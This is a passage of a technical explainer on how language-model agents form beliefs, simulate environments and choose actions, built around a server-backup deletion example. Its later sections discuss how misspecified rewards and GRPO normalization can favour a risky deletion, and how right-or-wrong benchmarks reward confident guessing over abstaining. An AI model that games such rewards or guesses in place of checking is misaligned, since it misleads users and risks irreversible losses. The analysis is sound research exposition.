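*Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that choose among many tools, explicitly accounts for such an error. Its guarantees carry over to agents that cannot see the state, with a loss term based on the largest gap between the true belief and the agent's approximation. Even a small gap can cause a large loss when the stakes are high. In the Tiger problem, an error of 0.07 in the belief changes the expected value of opening a door by 7.7, which is more than the entire expected value of opening it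 after two agreeing readings.

### Separate beliefs in newer agents

Some newer agents keep a separate belief without a complete model of the environment. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to work together. The first writes the belief as a list of short claims about the world, each with one of seven labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". The second chooses an action from the goal, this list and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history. Training rewarded both models for completing the task, and also rewarded the first for claims that a larger language model judged consistent and correct.

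Singh and colleagues trained the pair on text-based quests and tested it on quests, treasure hunts and cooking tasks. The agent with the full history was also trained on the quests with reinforcement learning. The table gives average success rates for two base models.

| What the agent acts on | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Claims labelled only "confirmed" or "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
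| The full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| A summary without labels | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Performance was worse with two labels than with seven, which suggests that degrees of uncertainty are useful in themselves. But the full history worked better than the labelled claims in one case. On the cooking tasks, the larger model succeeded 75.5% of the time with the full history and 69.0% with the labelled claims.

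The beliefs were also less accurate than one might expect from the success rates. Singh and colleagues assigned each label a probability and measured its squared distance from the truth. The average improved from 0.40 to about 0.28 over the first 14 steps, which is still worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would score. This is partly because the scoring counts "unknown" as a probability of zero.

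Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, left the language model unchanged and gave it a belief that it could choose to consult. Most world models for agents only simulate what would follow from an action. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to find out what is uncertain now, because a few simulations can miss an unlikely danger. In the backup example, where the new backup is damaged with probability 0.1, five simulated deletions would all end well with probability 0.59, whereas asking directly about the new backup would reveal the risk at once.

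To test the idea, they wrote belief programs by hand for three text-based benchmarks, covering household tasks, elementary science experiments and grid navigation. In the household tasks, the program starts by giving equal probability to every place the game could have put an object. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

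In one task, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg, heat it and put it in the bin. The kitchen had 25 places to look. The program gave seven of them a probability of 0.14 each of holding the egg, and after five unsuccessful searches it gave the remaining two, the sink and the bin, 0.50 each. The egg was already in the bin, and the model completed the task in 20 steps. With only a tool that checks whether an action is valid, the model searched cabinets and drawers where the game never puts eggs, and ran out of steps at 30.

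Kumar and colleagues tested Sonnet and two smaller models, each with two scaffolds. Agents with both the belief and the validity check did better than the unaided agent in every case. Sonnet already solved most of the household and science tasks, so it mainly saved a few steps on those, but the belief brought substantial gains on the grid. An explicit belief seems to help most when a task is hard for the model.

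As in the Tiger test, some of this benefit comes from extra information in the program, in this case about where the game can place an egg. A version that reported only what the agent had already seen helped less than the full belief, but it also lacked that information. In a cleaner test, Kumar and colleagues made some hiding places much more likely than others and compared two programs that listed the same possible places, only one of which gave the probabilities. Agents with either program ended with similar success rates, but those with the probabilities reached them in fewer steps.

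Kumar and colleagues also kept the history and the task instructions in the prompt, which helped in one of their examples. Qwen3-14B had to grow an orange tree from seeds that, according to the instructions, were in the bathroom. The belief program did not include this information and gave each of six rooms, including the bathroom, a probability of 0.17, so an agent that relied on the program alone would have had no reason to try the bathroom first. The model followed the instructions and went straight there. It then queried the program for a flower pot, found one in the greenhouse and completed the task. Without the belief program, it had planted a seed in the bathtub and scored 39 out of 100.

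## How a language model stands in for the world's transitions

To grow an orange tree, Qwen3-14B needed both the location of the flower pot and the fact that a seed grows in a pot of soil, not in a bathtub. The second is a fact about the transition function. A language-model agent usually gets such facts from its training and can use them explicitly or implicitly.

In *explicit simulation*, the scaffold gives the model a situation and an action and has it predict what happens next, such as what the server's disk will contain after `rm old_backup.tar`. In *implicit simulation*, the model only names its next command. Its knowledge of what commands do has to shape the action probabilities directly, without a stated prediction that anyone could check. A model that writes "if I delete this file, then..." before acting is doing some explicit simulation. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions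 Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "implicit" more narrowly, for methods in which the model writes and judges partial solutions without describing the states they lead to.

An explicit simulator can predict the next state or only the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action. Such predictions are easy to check, because a program can run the action and compare the result with the prediction. But the true probability of an observation depends on the state, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a realistic state may be too large to write into a prompt. Some of the state may also be hidden. If the scaffold queries a simulator for the result of the check on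 the new backup, even a perfect simulator can only predict "sound" with probability 0.9.

### Searching with a simulator

An agent with a simulator can search through possible actions without carrying them out. Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023) built such a search, LLM-MCTS, around GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*. They tested it in VirtualHome, the simulated household that Huang and colleagues had used. Suppose a robot has to put an apple in the fridge but does not know where the apple is.

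1. GPT-3.5 answers several times where each object might be, and its answers form the starting belief.
2. The search program draws one position for every object from the belief, which gives it a complete imagined house.
3. It tries out a sequence of actions in that house. After each history h that it has met before, it picks the action a with the highest score (given below).
4. When it meets a new history, it continues with random actions until the task is done or the sequence gets too long. It then adds the resulting reward to the averages of the actions it had chosen.
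5. After a fixed number of trials, the robot carries out the action with the highest average reward. The program updates the belief with what the robot sees, and the search starts again.

The score in the third step is

Q(h, a) + c × π̂(a | h) × √N(h) ÷ (N(h, a) + 1)

Here Q is the action's average reward so far, N(h) is the number of times the program has visited the history, N(h, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c is a constant. π̂ is an estimate of GPT-3.5's policy, which the program gets by sampling several answers and matching them to permitted actions.

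Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a history 16 times. It tried "open the cupboard" 10 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and "open the fridge" 6 times, with an average of 0.3. If GPT-3.5 chooses the cupboard with probability 0.3 and the fridge with probability 0.7, the scores are 0.61 and 0.70, so the program tries the fridge next. The more often the program tries an action, the less GPT-3.5's probability counts in that action's score and the more the average reward does.

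In this algorithm, Zhao and colleagues assume that the transition function is known and deterministic, so GPT-3.5 does not predict the effects of actions. It provides only the belief about where things are and the policy that guides the search.

In apartments where objects were distributed differently from the example data, GPT-3.5 alone completed 74% of the tasks with a single object and 7% of new combinations of three tasks. With the search, it completed 83% and 39%. Without GPT-3.5's policy, the search completed no tasks, because there were too many possible sequences to try. When the language model's belief was replaced with one that gave every position equal probability, the search completed at most 3% of the tasks in any category.

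### When to use the model as a simulator

Zhao and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb for choosing between the two uses: prefer whichever has the shorter description. It comes from a theorem in learning theory, which holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

expected error ≤ training error + √((description length + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2m)

Of two methods that fit the training data equally well, the one with the shorter description has the better guarantee on new cases.

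If 1,000 cities each have direct flights to ten others, a world model is a list of those 10,000 flights. Naming a city takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 100,000 bits, and a standard shortest-path program can find routes from it. A policy has to give the next city for each of the one million pairs of current city and destination. That takes about 10 million bits, so the rule favours the world model.

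To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 supply the transitions this time, by naming the cities with direct flights from a given city, and had a search program combine the answers into routes. On 400 pairs of large cities and 400 pairs of middle-sized ones, the search found valid routes more often than GPT-3.5 did when writing whole routes itself. The gap was larger for middle-sized cities, which fits the rule because there are more of them. For a tourist itinerary, the rule favors having the model write the plan directly, because the itinerary is shorter than a description of every sight in the city.

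The argument is loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the training examples are independent, that the language model fits both kinds of data well, and that training a large network resembles learning a list or a table. A short description also helps little without an efficient search. In the household, the world model had a shorter description than the policy, but it failed completely until GPT-3.5's policy narrowed the search.

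The policy "run the check, and delete only if the new backup is sound" is far shorter than a description of everything the server's commands do, so for this one task the rule favours using the language model as a policy. The rule may not favour this for an agent with thousands of different tasks on the same server, because the agent needs a policy for each task but only one world model.

### How accurate the predictions are

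*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 was given the complete current state, an action and, in most versions of the test, the rules of the game, and had to write out the next state. An answer counted as correct only if every property of every object was right.

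When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the result correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effects of an action (up to 77.1%) than on the changes the environment then made by itself (up to 49.7%). For example, turning on a tap directly changes only the tap, but a cup in the sink then fills with water. The game's rules mattered most for these secondary changes. Without the rules, GPT-4 had to rely on its training, and its accuracy on secondary changes fell to 24.4% at best. On a sample from five games on which GPT-4 had done poorly, four of the researchers averaged 80%, while GPT-4 scored 49%.

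Wang and colleagues calculate that with 59.9% accuracy per step, a simulation would be entirely correct after ten steps less than 1% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that every error matters. Yang and colleagues argue that many errors do not matter for choosing an action. To adapt their example, suppose two actions have true values of 80 and 100. A simulator that estimates them at 20 and 100 makes a larger error than one that estimates them at 95 and 90, but only the first ranks the better action higher.

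They therefore tested predictions over whole tasks, using the same 31 games with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In one test, the real game ran the first part of a correct solution, and the language model simulated the rest and had to predict the final score and outcome. Accuracy fell as the simulated part grew from a quarter of the solution to all of it. A task's difficulty depended less on its number of steps than on a few critical steps and whether it needed specialised knowledge.

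The test included only correct solutions, so a model would not have lost marks for approving bad plans. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For the server, this is the most important gap, because the purpose of simulating a deletion is to find out when it would go wrong.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 newer models a harder test. Each model received the record of a session in a program, such as a database, a game or a set of office tools, and had to predict how the program would respond to one more action. The researchers ran the action to get the correct answer. The 1,632 tasks are not comparable with the text games, because the models had to work out the current state from the history.

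| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.3% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 14.5% |
| Digital World Model | 5.2% |

The score for Claude Opus 5.5 is misleading. The model refused 41% of the tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and each refusal counted as a failure. It was right on about 45% of the tasks it answered, though these may have been easier than the rest.

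The last two models in the table are specialised simulators, and the second was made by Patronus AI, the company that created the test. Their low scores are surprising because *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, calls the large advantage of fine-tuned simulators over prompted ones one of the field's most consistent findings. Fine-tuning may teach a model the environments it trains on without making it good at simulating others.

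Averaged over all 20 models, accuracy was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and the model only had to predict its output, but 5.1% when the action changed things beyond those it named. On the server, for example, deleting the old backup might break a scheduled job that reads it. Nearly all of the tasks with such side effects also had long histories, so the low accuracy could reflect difficulty in tracing side effects, in remembering distant events, or both. GPT-6 Astra's lead came mostly from tasks with both side effects and long histories, where it scored 33.5% and the median for the other models was 2.2%.

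GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week even though it fails half of these tests, because an agent that can run a command and read the result does not need to predict the output exactly. It needs a good prediction mainly when it cannot undo the action.

### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent needs a world model even if it never states a prediction, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

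The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the full state. Each goal is a set of up to n subgoals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's policy must be deterministic, and for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

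The proof is based on offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability 0.9 on each attempt, and the robot can always go back and try again. Its goal is either to press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press a right button and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. It presses the right button when k is 50 and the left one when k is 99, and it switches at about 90. An observer who knows only which button the robot pressed for each k can therefore estimate the probability that the door opens.

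For a transition with true probability P, the error of this estimate is at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for P = 0.9.

| Number of subgoals (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An agent must have an accurate model of the world's transitions if it has even a tenth of the best possible chance of success at long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only for the right next state can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

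They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.01, the error limit for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the recovered estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning that a rare disaster is possible.

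The theorem also does not apply to the server, because the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and nobody can bring back a deleted backup.

The server also has a hidden state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to policies that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

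The extension holds when the goals concern the true state, even if the agent cannot tell whether it has achieved them, but fails when they concern only observations. For example, an agent whose goal is for the new backup to be sound must know how its actions affect the backup, while an agent whose goal is a message reporting that the backup is sound may only need to know how to get that message. Cifuentes leaves open how much the second kind of agent must have learned about the world.

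The theorem implies that if a language model is competent across the required goals, its choices encode a world model, although Richens and colleagues stress that the agent need not use the world model to plan. The theorem does not establish that any language model is this competent.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

Success at one kind of task is much weaker evidence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "east, north". The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and almost every turn it predicted was legal.

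Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared which continuations the models allowed after different routes. If two routes end at the same junction with the same destination ahead, the same continuations should be possible after both. The model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and a model trained on random journeys scored 0.50. Chattopadhayay and Halder worry about this fault, in which a model behaves differently after histories that leave the agent in the same position. The map implied by the random-journey model's directions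 had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional slips cannot explain the result.

The faults mattered once the journey left the planned route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-journey model still completed 97% of journeys with half the turns replaced.

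These results are compatible with the theorem. The shortest-route model was good at one narrow kind of goal and failed as soon as the task required more, as expected of an agent without an accurate model of the streets. The random-journey model is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because it handled detours well despite its incoherent map. A model can apparently be accurate enough for a fairly wide range of journeys and still contain many false streets.

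### Knowledge that does not reach the action

Two studies from 2026 found that some language models had knowledge that their action probabilities did not reflect.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 to write plans for two classical planning problems, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. About 99% of its plans for new problems of the same size were valid. The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action, and compared two ways of telling valid actions from invalid ones.

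One method used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. It scored almost perfectly from the middle layers onward. The other method ranked the actions by the probability the model gave them. The table shows the share of plans in which every valid action ranked above every invalid one.

| Training data | Blocks | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of valid actions | 80% | 82% |
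| Random sequences that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

The model trained on optimal plans gave almost all the probability to the action it chose and almost none to any other, valid or not. This is not necessarily a fault in a policy, since a valid action that leads away from the goal should be improbable. The low figures therefore concern actions the model did not choose, and they are compatible with nearly perfect plans. However, such a model's probabilities do not show which actions are possible.

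With six to ten blocks instead of the three to five in training, the probes still worked well but the plans did not. The model trained on optimal plans reached the goal in 59% of six-block problems and 6% of ten-block problems. The model trained on random sequences, which had ranked actions best, never reached the goal. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the information the probes found affected the model's choices.

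Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Represented but Not Used*, on a quantity closer to the model's choice, the value of each action. They studied two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B in a small maze, where the agent sees only the neighbouring squares, and in a simulated online shop. In the maze, an action's value depended on the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In the shop, it was the average final reward over 40 continuations by the same model. They trained linear probes to rank actions by these values and compared the probe's choice with the model's.

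| | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shop | 40–44% of decisions | 8–13% |

In one typical failure, the agent went back and forth between the same squares although it had already seen that the way was blocked.

A probe learns from the correct answers, so part of its success may come from its own training. To find out whether the model could use the information, Luo, Pan and colleagues changed the network's internal activity. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had learned made little consistent difference. They then added the typical difference in activity between better and worse actions, which did shift the model's choices. The smaller Qwen model's success rate in the maze rose from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's from 59% to 68%. In the shop, the larger model's average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.45.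 In the maze, the program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move that the probe scored highest, which may have contributed to the gain.

All the models in the two studies are small by current standards, and frontier models may make better use of the information they encode. Still, the results complicate the claim that a language model "simulates the world" when it acts, because a network can encode accurate information about an action's consequences while its choice depends on something else. The procedure of Richens and colleagues would miss this information, since it recovers only what affects the agent's choices, and they acknowledge that it may underestimate the information an agent encodes.

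On the server, a model might therefore encode the danger of deleting the old backup and still give the deletion a high probability. If it were asked to predict the outcome first, it could write the danger into the history, which could then influence the next command. But the agent would then depend on the prediction being accurate, and models still predict side effects with low accuracy.

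## The most likely action, the best action and the correct action

A model can encode the danger of deleting the old backup and still give the deletion a high probability. Calling that a mistake requires a standard outside the model's own probabilities, which can be either the best action or the correct action.

The *most likely action* is the one to which the policy gives the highest probability, given the history. The *best action* has the highest expected value, given the belief. A *correct action* satisfies the task's requirements in the actual state. The expected value of an action a is

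value(a) = the sum of b(s) × Q(s, a) over all states s

where b(s) is the probability of state s under the belief, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking a in that state, including the rewards of whatever the agent does afterwards.

The most likely action depends on the model, the prompt and the scaffold. The best action depends on the available information, the options and the rewards, so it is the same for every agent that shares them. Whether an action is correct depends on the state, including the hidden part. An agent that cannot see the whole state can therefore choose the best action every time and still sometimes choose an incorrect one.

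### Probably correct and still a bad choice

Suppose the task on the server is to delete the old backup if the new one is sound and to keep it otherwise. In 95% of comparable records, an administrator deletes at this point, and in 5% the administrator runs a check. A model that fits these records perfectly gives deletion a probability of 95% and a check a probability of 5%.

Deleting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Checking first reduces the value by 1 but lets the agent delete only when it is safe, so its expected value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

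| Action | Probability under the model | Expected value | Chance of a correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.95 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Check, then decide | 0.05 | 8 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Deleting is the most likely action and turns out to be correct nine times out of ten, but it has the lowest expected value of the three actions. If p is the probability that the new backup is sound, deleting is worth 110p − 100 and checking first is worth 10p − 1. Stopping is best when p is below 0.1, checking when p is between 0.1 and 0.99, and deleting only when p is above 0.99. This calculation does not use the 95% from the records.

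The best action can also differ from the correct one. If the server had no check, stopping would be best, because its expected value is 0 and that of deleting is −1, although deleting would be correct in nine cases out of ten. Judging an agent by single outcomes is misleading for the same reason. An evaluator who looked only at how each task ended would approve 90% of the unchecked deletions, even though every one was a bad decision.

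Choosing the most likely action every time does not help either. The agent then always deletes, so its choice no longer varies between runs, but it loses 1 per task on average. An agent that sampled from the model's probabilities would check one time in twenty and lose only 0.55.

### What each stage of training makes likely

After pre-training, a likely action is one that an author would probably have written next. The authors may have had different stakes or better information than the agent. The administrators in the records may have been deleting unimportant files, or may have checked the new backup on another screen before typing. Either would make deletion common in the records without making it the best action for the agent.

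Reinforcement learning starts from these probabilities and raises those of the actions that earned reward. If a penalty with weight β keeps the new policy close to the old one, the ideal result for a single decision is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(value ÷ β)

where the penalty is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Starting from 0.95, the probability of deleting falls to 0.87 if β is 9, to 0.49 if β is 3 and to 0.002 if β is 1. With a light penalty and accurate rewards, the best action becomes by far the most likely.

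The rewards are often less accurate than that. The table compares four ways of scoring the server task. It assumes that an agent that checks will delete only if the new backup is sound.

| What earns the reward | Delete | Check first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original gains and losses | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 if the disk has free space | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 if the disk has free space and a sound backup remains | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
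| 1 if the ending is correct | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The second rule makes deletion even more likely than it was in the records. Under the third, an agent gains nothing by checking, because a lost backup and a cautious stop get the same score. When people provide the reward, it also reflects their preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a network trained to predict their ratings learns the same bias.

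A training method can also discard information that the rewards contain. GRPO, for example, divides the rewards in each group of attempts by their standard deviation. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to admit what they do not know, points out that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO always favors the abstentions, as long as abstaining earns even slightly more reward than a wrong answer.

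The same arithmetic has a worse effect in the server example. Suppose eight attempts start from the same copy of the server, and four delete while four check. If the new backup is sound, the rewards are 10 for deleting and 9 for checking, and after the division each deletion scores +1 and each check −1. If the backup is damaged, the rewards are −100 for deleting and −1 for checking, and the scores are reversed. A loss of 99 therefore counts the same as a gain of 1. Since nine servers in ten have a sound backup, the training favours deletion. Without the division, a deletion would score +0.5 on a sound server and −49.5 on a damaged one, and the training would favour the check.

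The method also needs some variety among the attempts. If the model deletes 95% of the time, the probability that all eight attempts delete is 0.66. When that happens, they all earn the same reward, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that server.

### Why well-fitted models produce false statements

Pre-training has its own limitation, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* on how often a *base model*, one that has only been through pre-training, generates errors. Their proof turns the model into a classifier.

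1. Divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The task is to say which items are valid.
3. Let the model take the test by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

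The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

The quantity δ measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts it accepts and their true total probability.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The model gives each valid text it rejects a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. If the model's total probability for rejected texts is right to within δ, it must have given errors nearly all the probability that belonged to those valid texts.

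Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the training text, and a model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. With δ at zero, the lower limit on the error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

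Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down a little would reduce the training error. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training error under this scaling, and training continues until such slopes are close to zero. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

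For facts that follow no pattern, the limit depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. With N training examples, the error rate satisfies the following with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ (share of examples whose fact appears exactly once) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The formula uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, the correction terms lower this minimum to about 8% with a million examples, but only to about 19% with a billion.

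This version of the result assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. It does not assume any particular network, or even that the model works by predicting the next word.

An agent's commands depend on both repeated and one-off facts. Many documents describe what `rm` normally does, so a model should rarely get it wrong. The name of last night's backup file on one server is a one-off fact, like an obscure person's birthday. If the prompt does not contain the name, a well-fitted base model will produce a plausible one.

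### Disputes about the argument

The proof implies that a model can avoid errors only by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing statements that were not in its training data. Any model that gives some probability to new statements will, with high probability, also give some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Their analysis uses an earlier version of the theory, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

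Their proof relies on two strong assumptions from the earlier theory. The first is that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, whatever it means. The second is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can tell which new statements are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes this as the difference between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. It also reports simulations by Miao and Kearns in which false statements increased with the share of novel facts in the training data, as the earlier theory predicts.

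Rare facts do not explain one well-known error. Language models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in the training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, acknowledges this and suggests that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

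*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats false statements as failures of the model's picture of the world, not mainly as a problem of confidence. It agrees that abstaining helps, but points out that a model with perfect access to the relevant documents may still misread them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view and classifies confident false statements as a form of miscalibration.

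This last view does not contradict the claim that well-calibrated models make errors, because the two use "calibrated" in different senses. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in the sense of the proof. If it then samples "3 July" and states it as a fact, the confidence of the sentence does not match its 1-in-365 chance of being right, which is what Hu and colleagues mean by miscalibration. An agent's commands have the same problem, since the scaffold runs `rm old_backup.tar` the same way whether the model gave it a probability of 0.95 or 0.4.

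Researchers also disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say only base models must make them, because a program with a database and a calculator could avoid them by answering a fixed set of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, as its title indicates, though it also criticises an earlier proof of inevitability for counting "I don't know" as an error. In the terms used here, "I don't know" may well be the best answer to a question about a birthday, even though it is not the correct one.

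### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's repairs to software work.

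If a wrong answer loses L points instead, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). In the usual benchmarks L is zero, so the threshold is also zero. On the server, a wrong deletion loses ten times as much as a right one gains, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The agent's chance of being right is 0.9, just below the threshold, so stopping is slightly better than deleting.

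In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects an attempt to reduce errors. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered the share of correct answers for all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions included the scoring rule, a version of the method improved every model's results under every rule tested.

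The models in this experiment were also far from choosing the best action. When told that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four abstained too rarely. Without the consistency check, each scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question.

The rewards used in training affect how often a model abstains. *KARL* found that rewarding only correct answers made models more accurate but eliminated abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward both for correct answers and for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, then did so on 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. A model that always abstained would also get full reward under this scheme, so presumably the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour keeps it answering. *Rewarding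 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

A question-and-answer test lets a model answer or abstain, but an agent can often also gather more information before it decides. On the server, answering corresponds to deleting, worth −1, and abstaining corresponds to stopping, worth 0, while gathering more information first is worth 8. An agent that has learned to say "I don't know" at the right times must still learn when to investigate.

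### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

Each action a model chooses becomes part of the history, and the model may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader always profits by buying before every rise and selling before every fall. A model learns from records of these trades, which omit the information the trader used to predict the price.

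As in the example of the prize and the frog, the model then predicts a profit with certainty even when it trades at random. Its true chance of a profit is one half if rises and falls are equally common. The trader's purchase was evidence of a coming rise because the trader had a reason to buy, but the model had no such reason.

Ortega and colleagues express the difference between observing an action and performing it with two versions of Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. If somebody who knows θ took the action, then

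P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

If the agent took the action itself, without knowing θ, then

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the agent performed action a instead of observing it. The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that an informed person would have taken this action.

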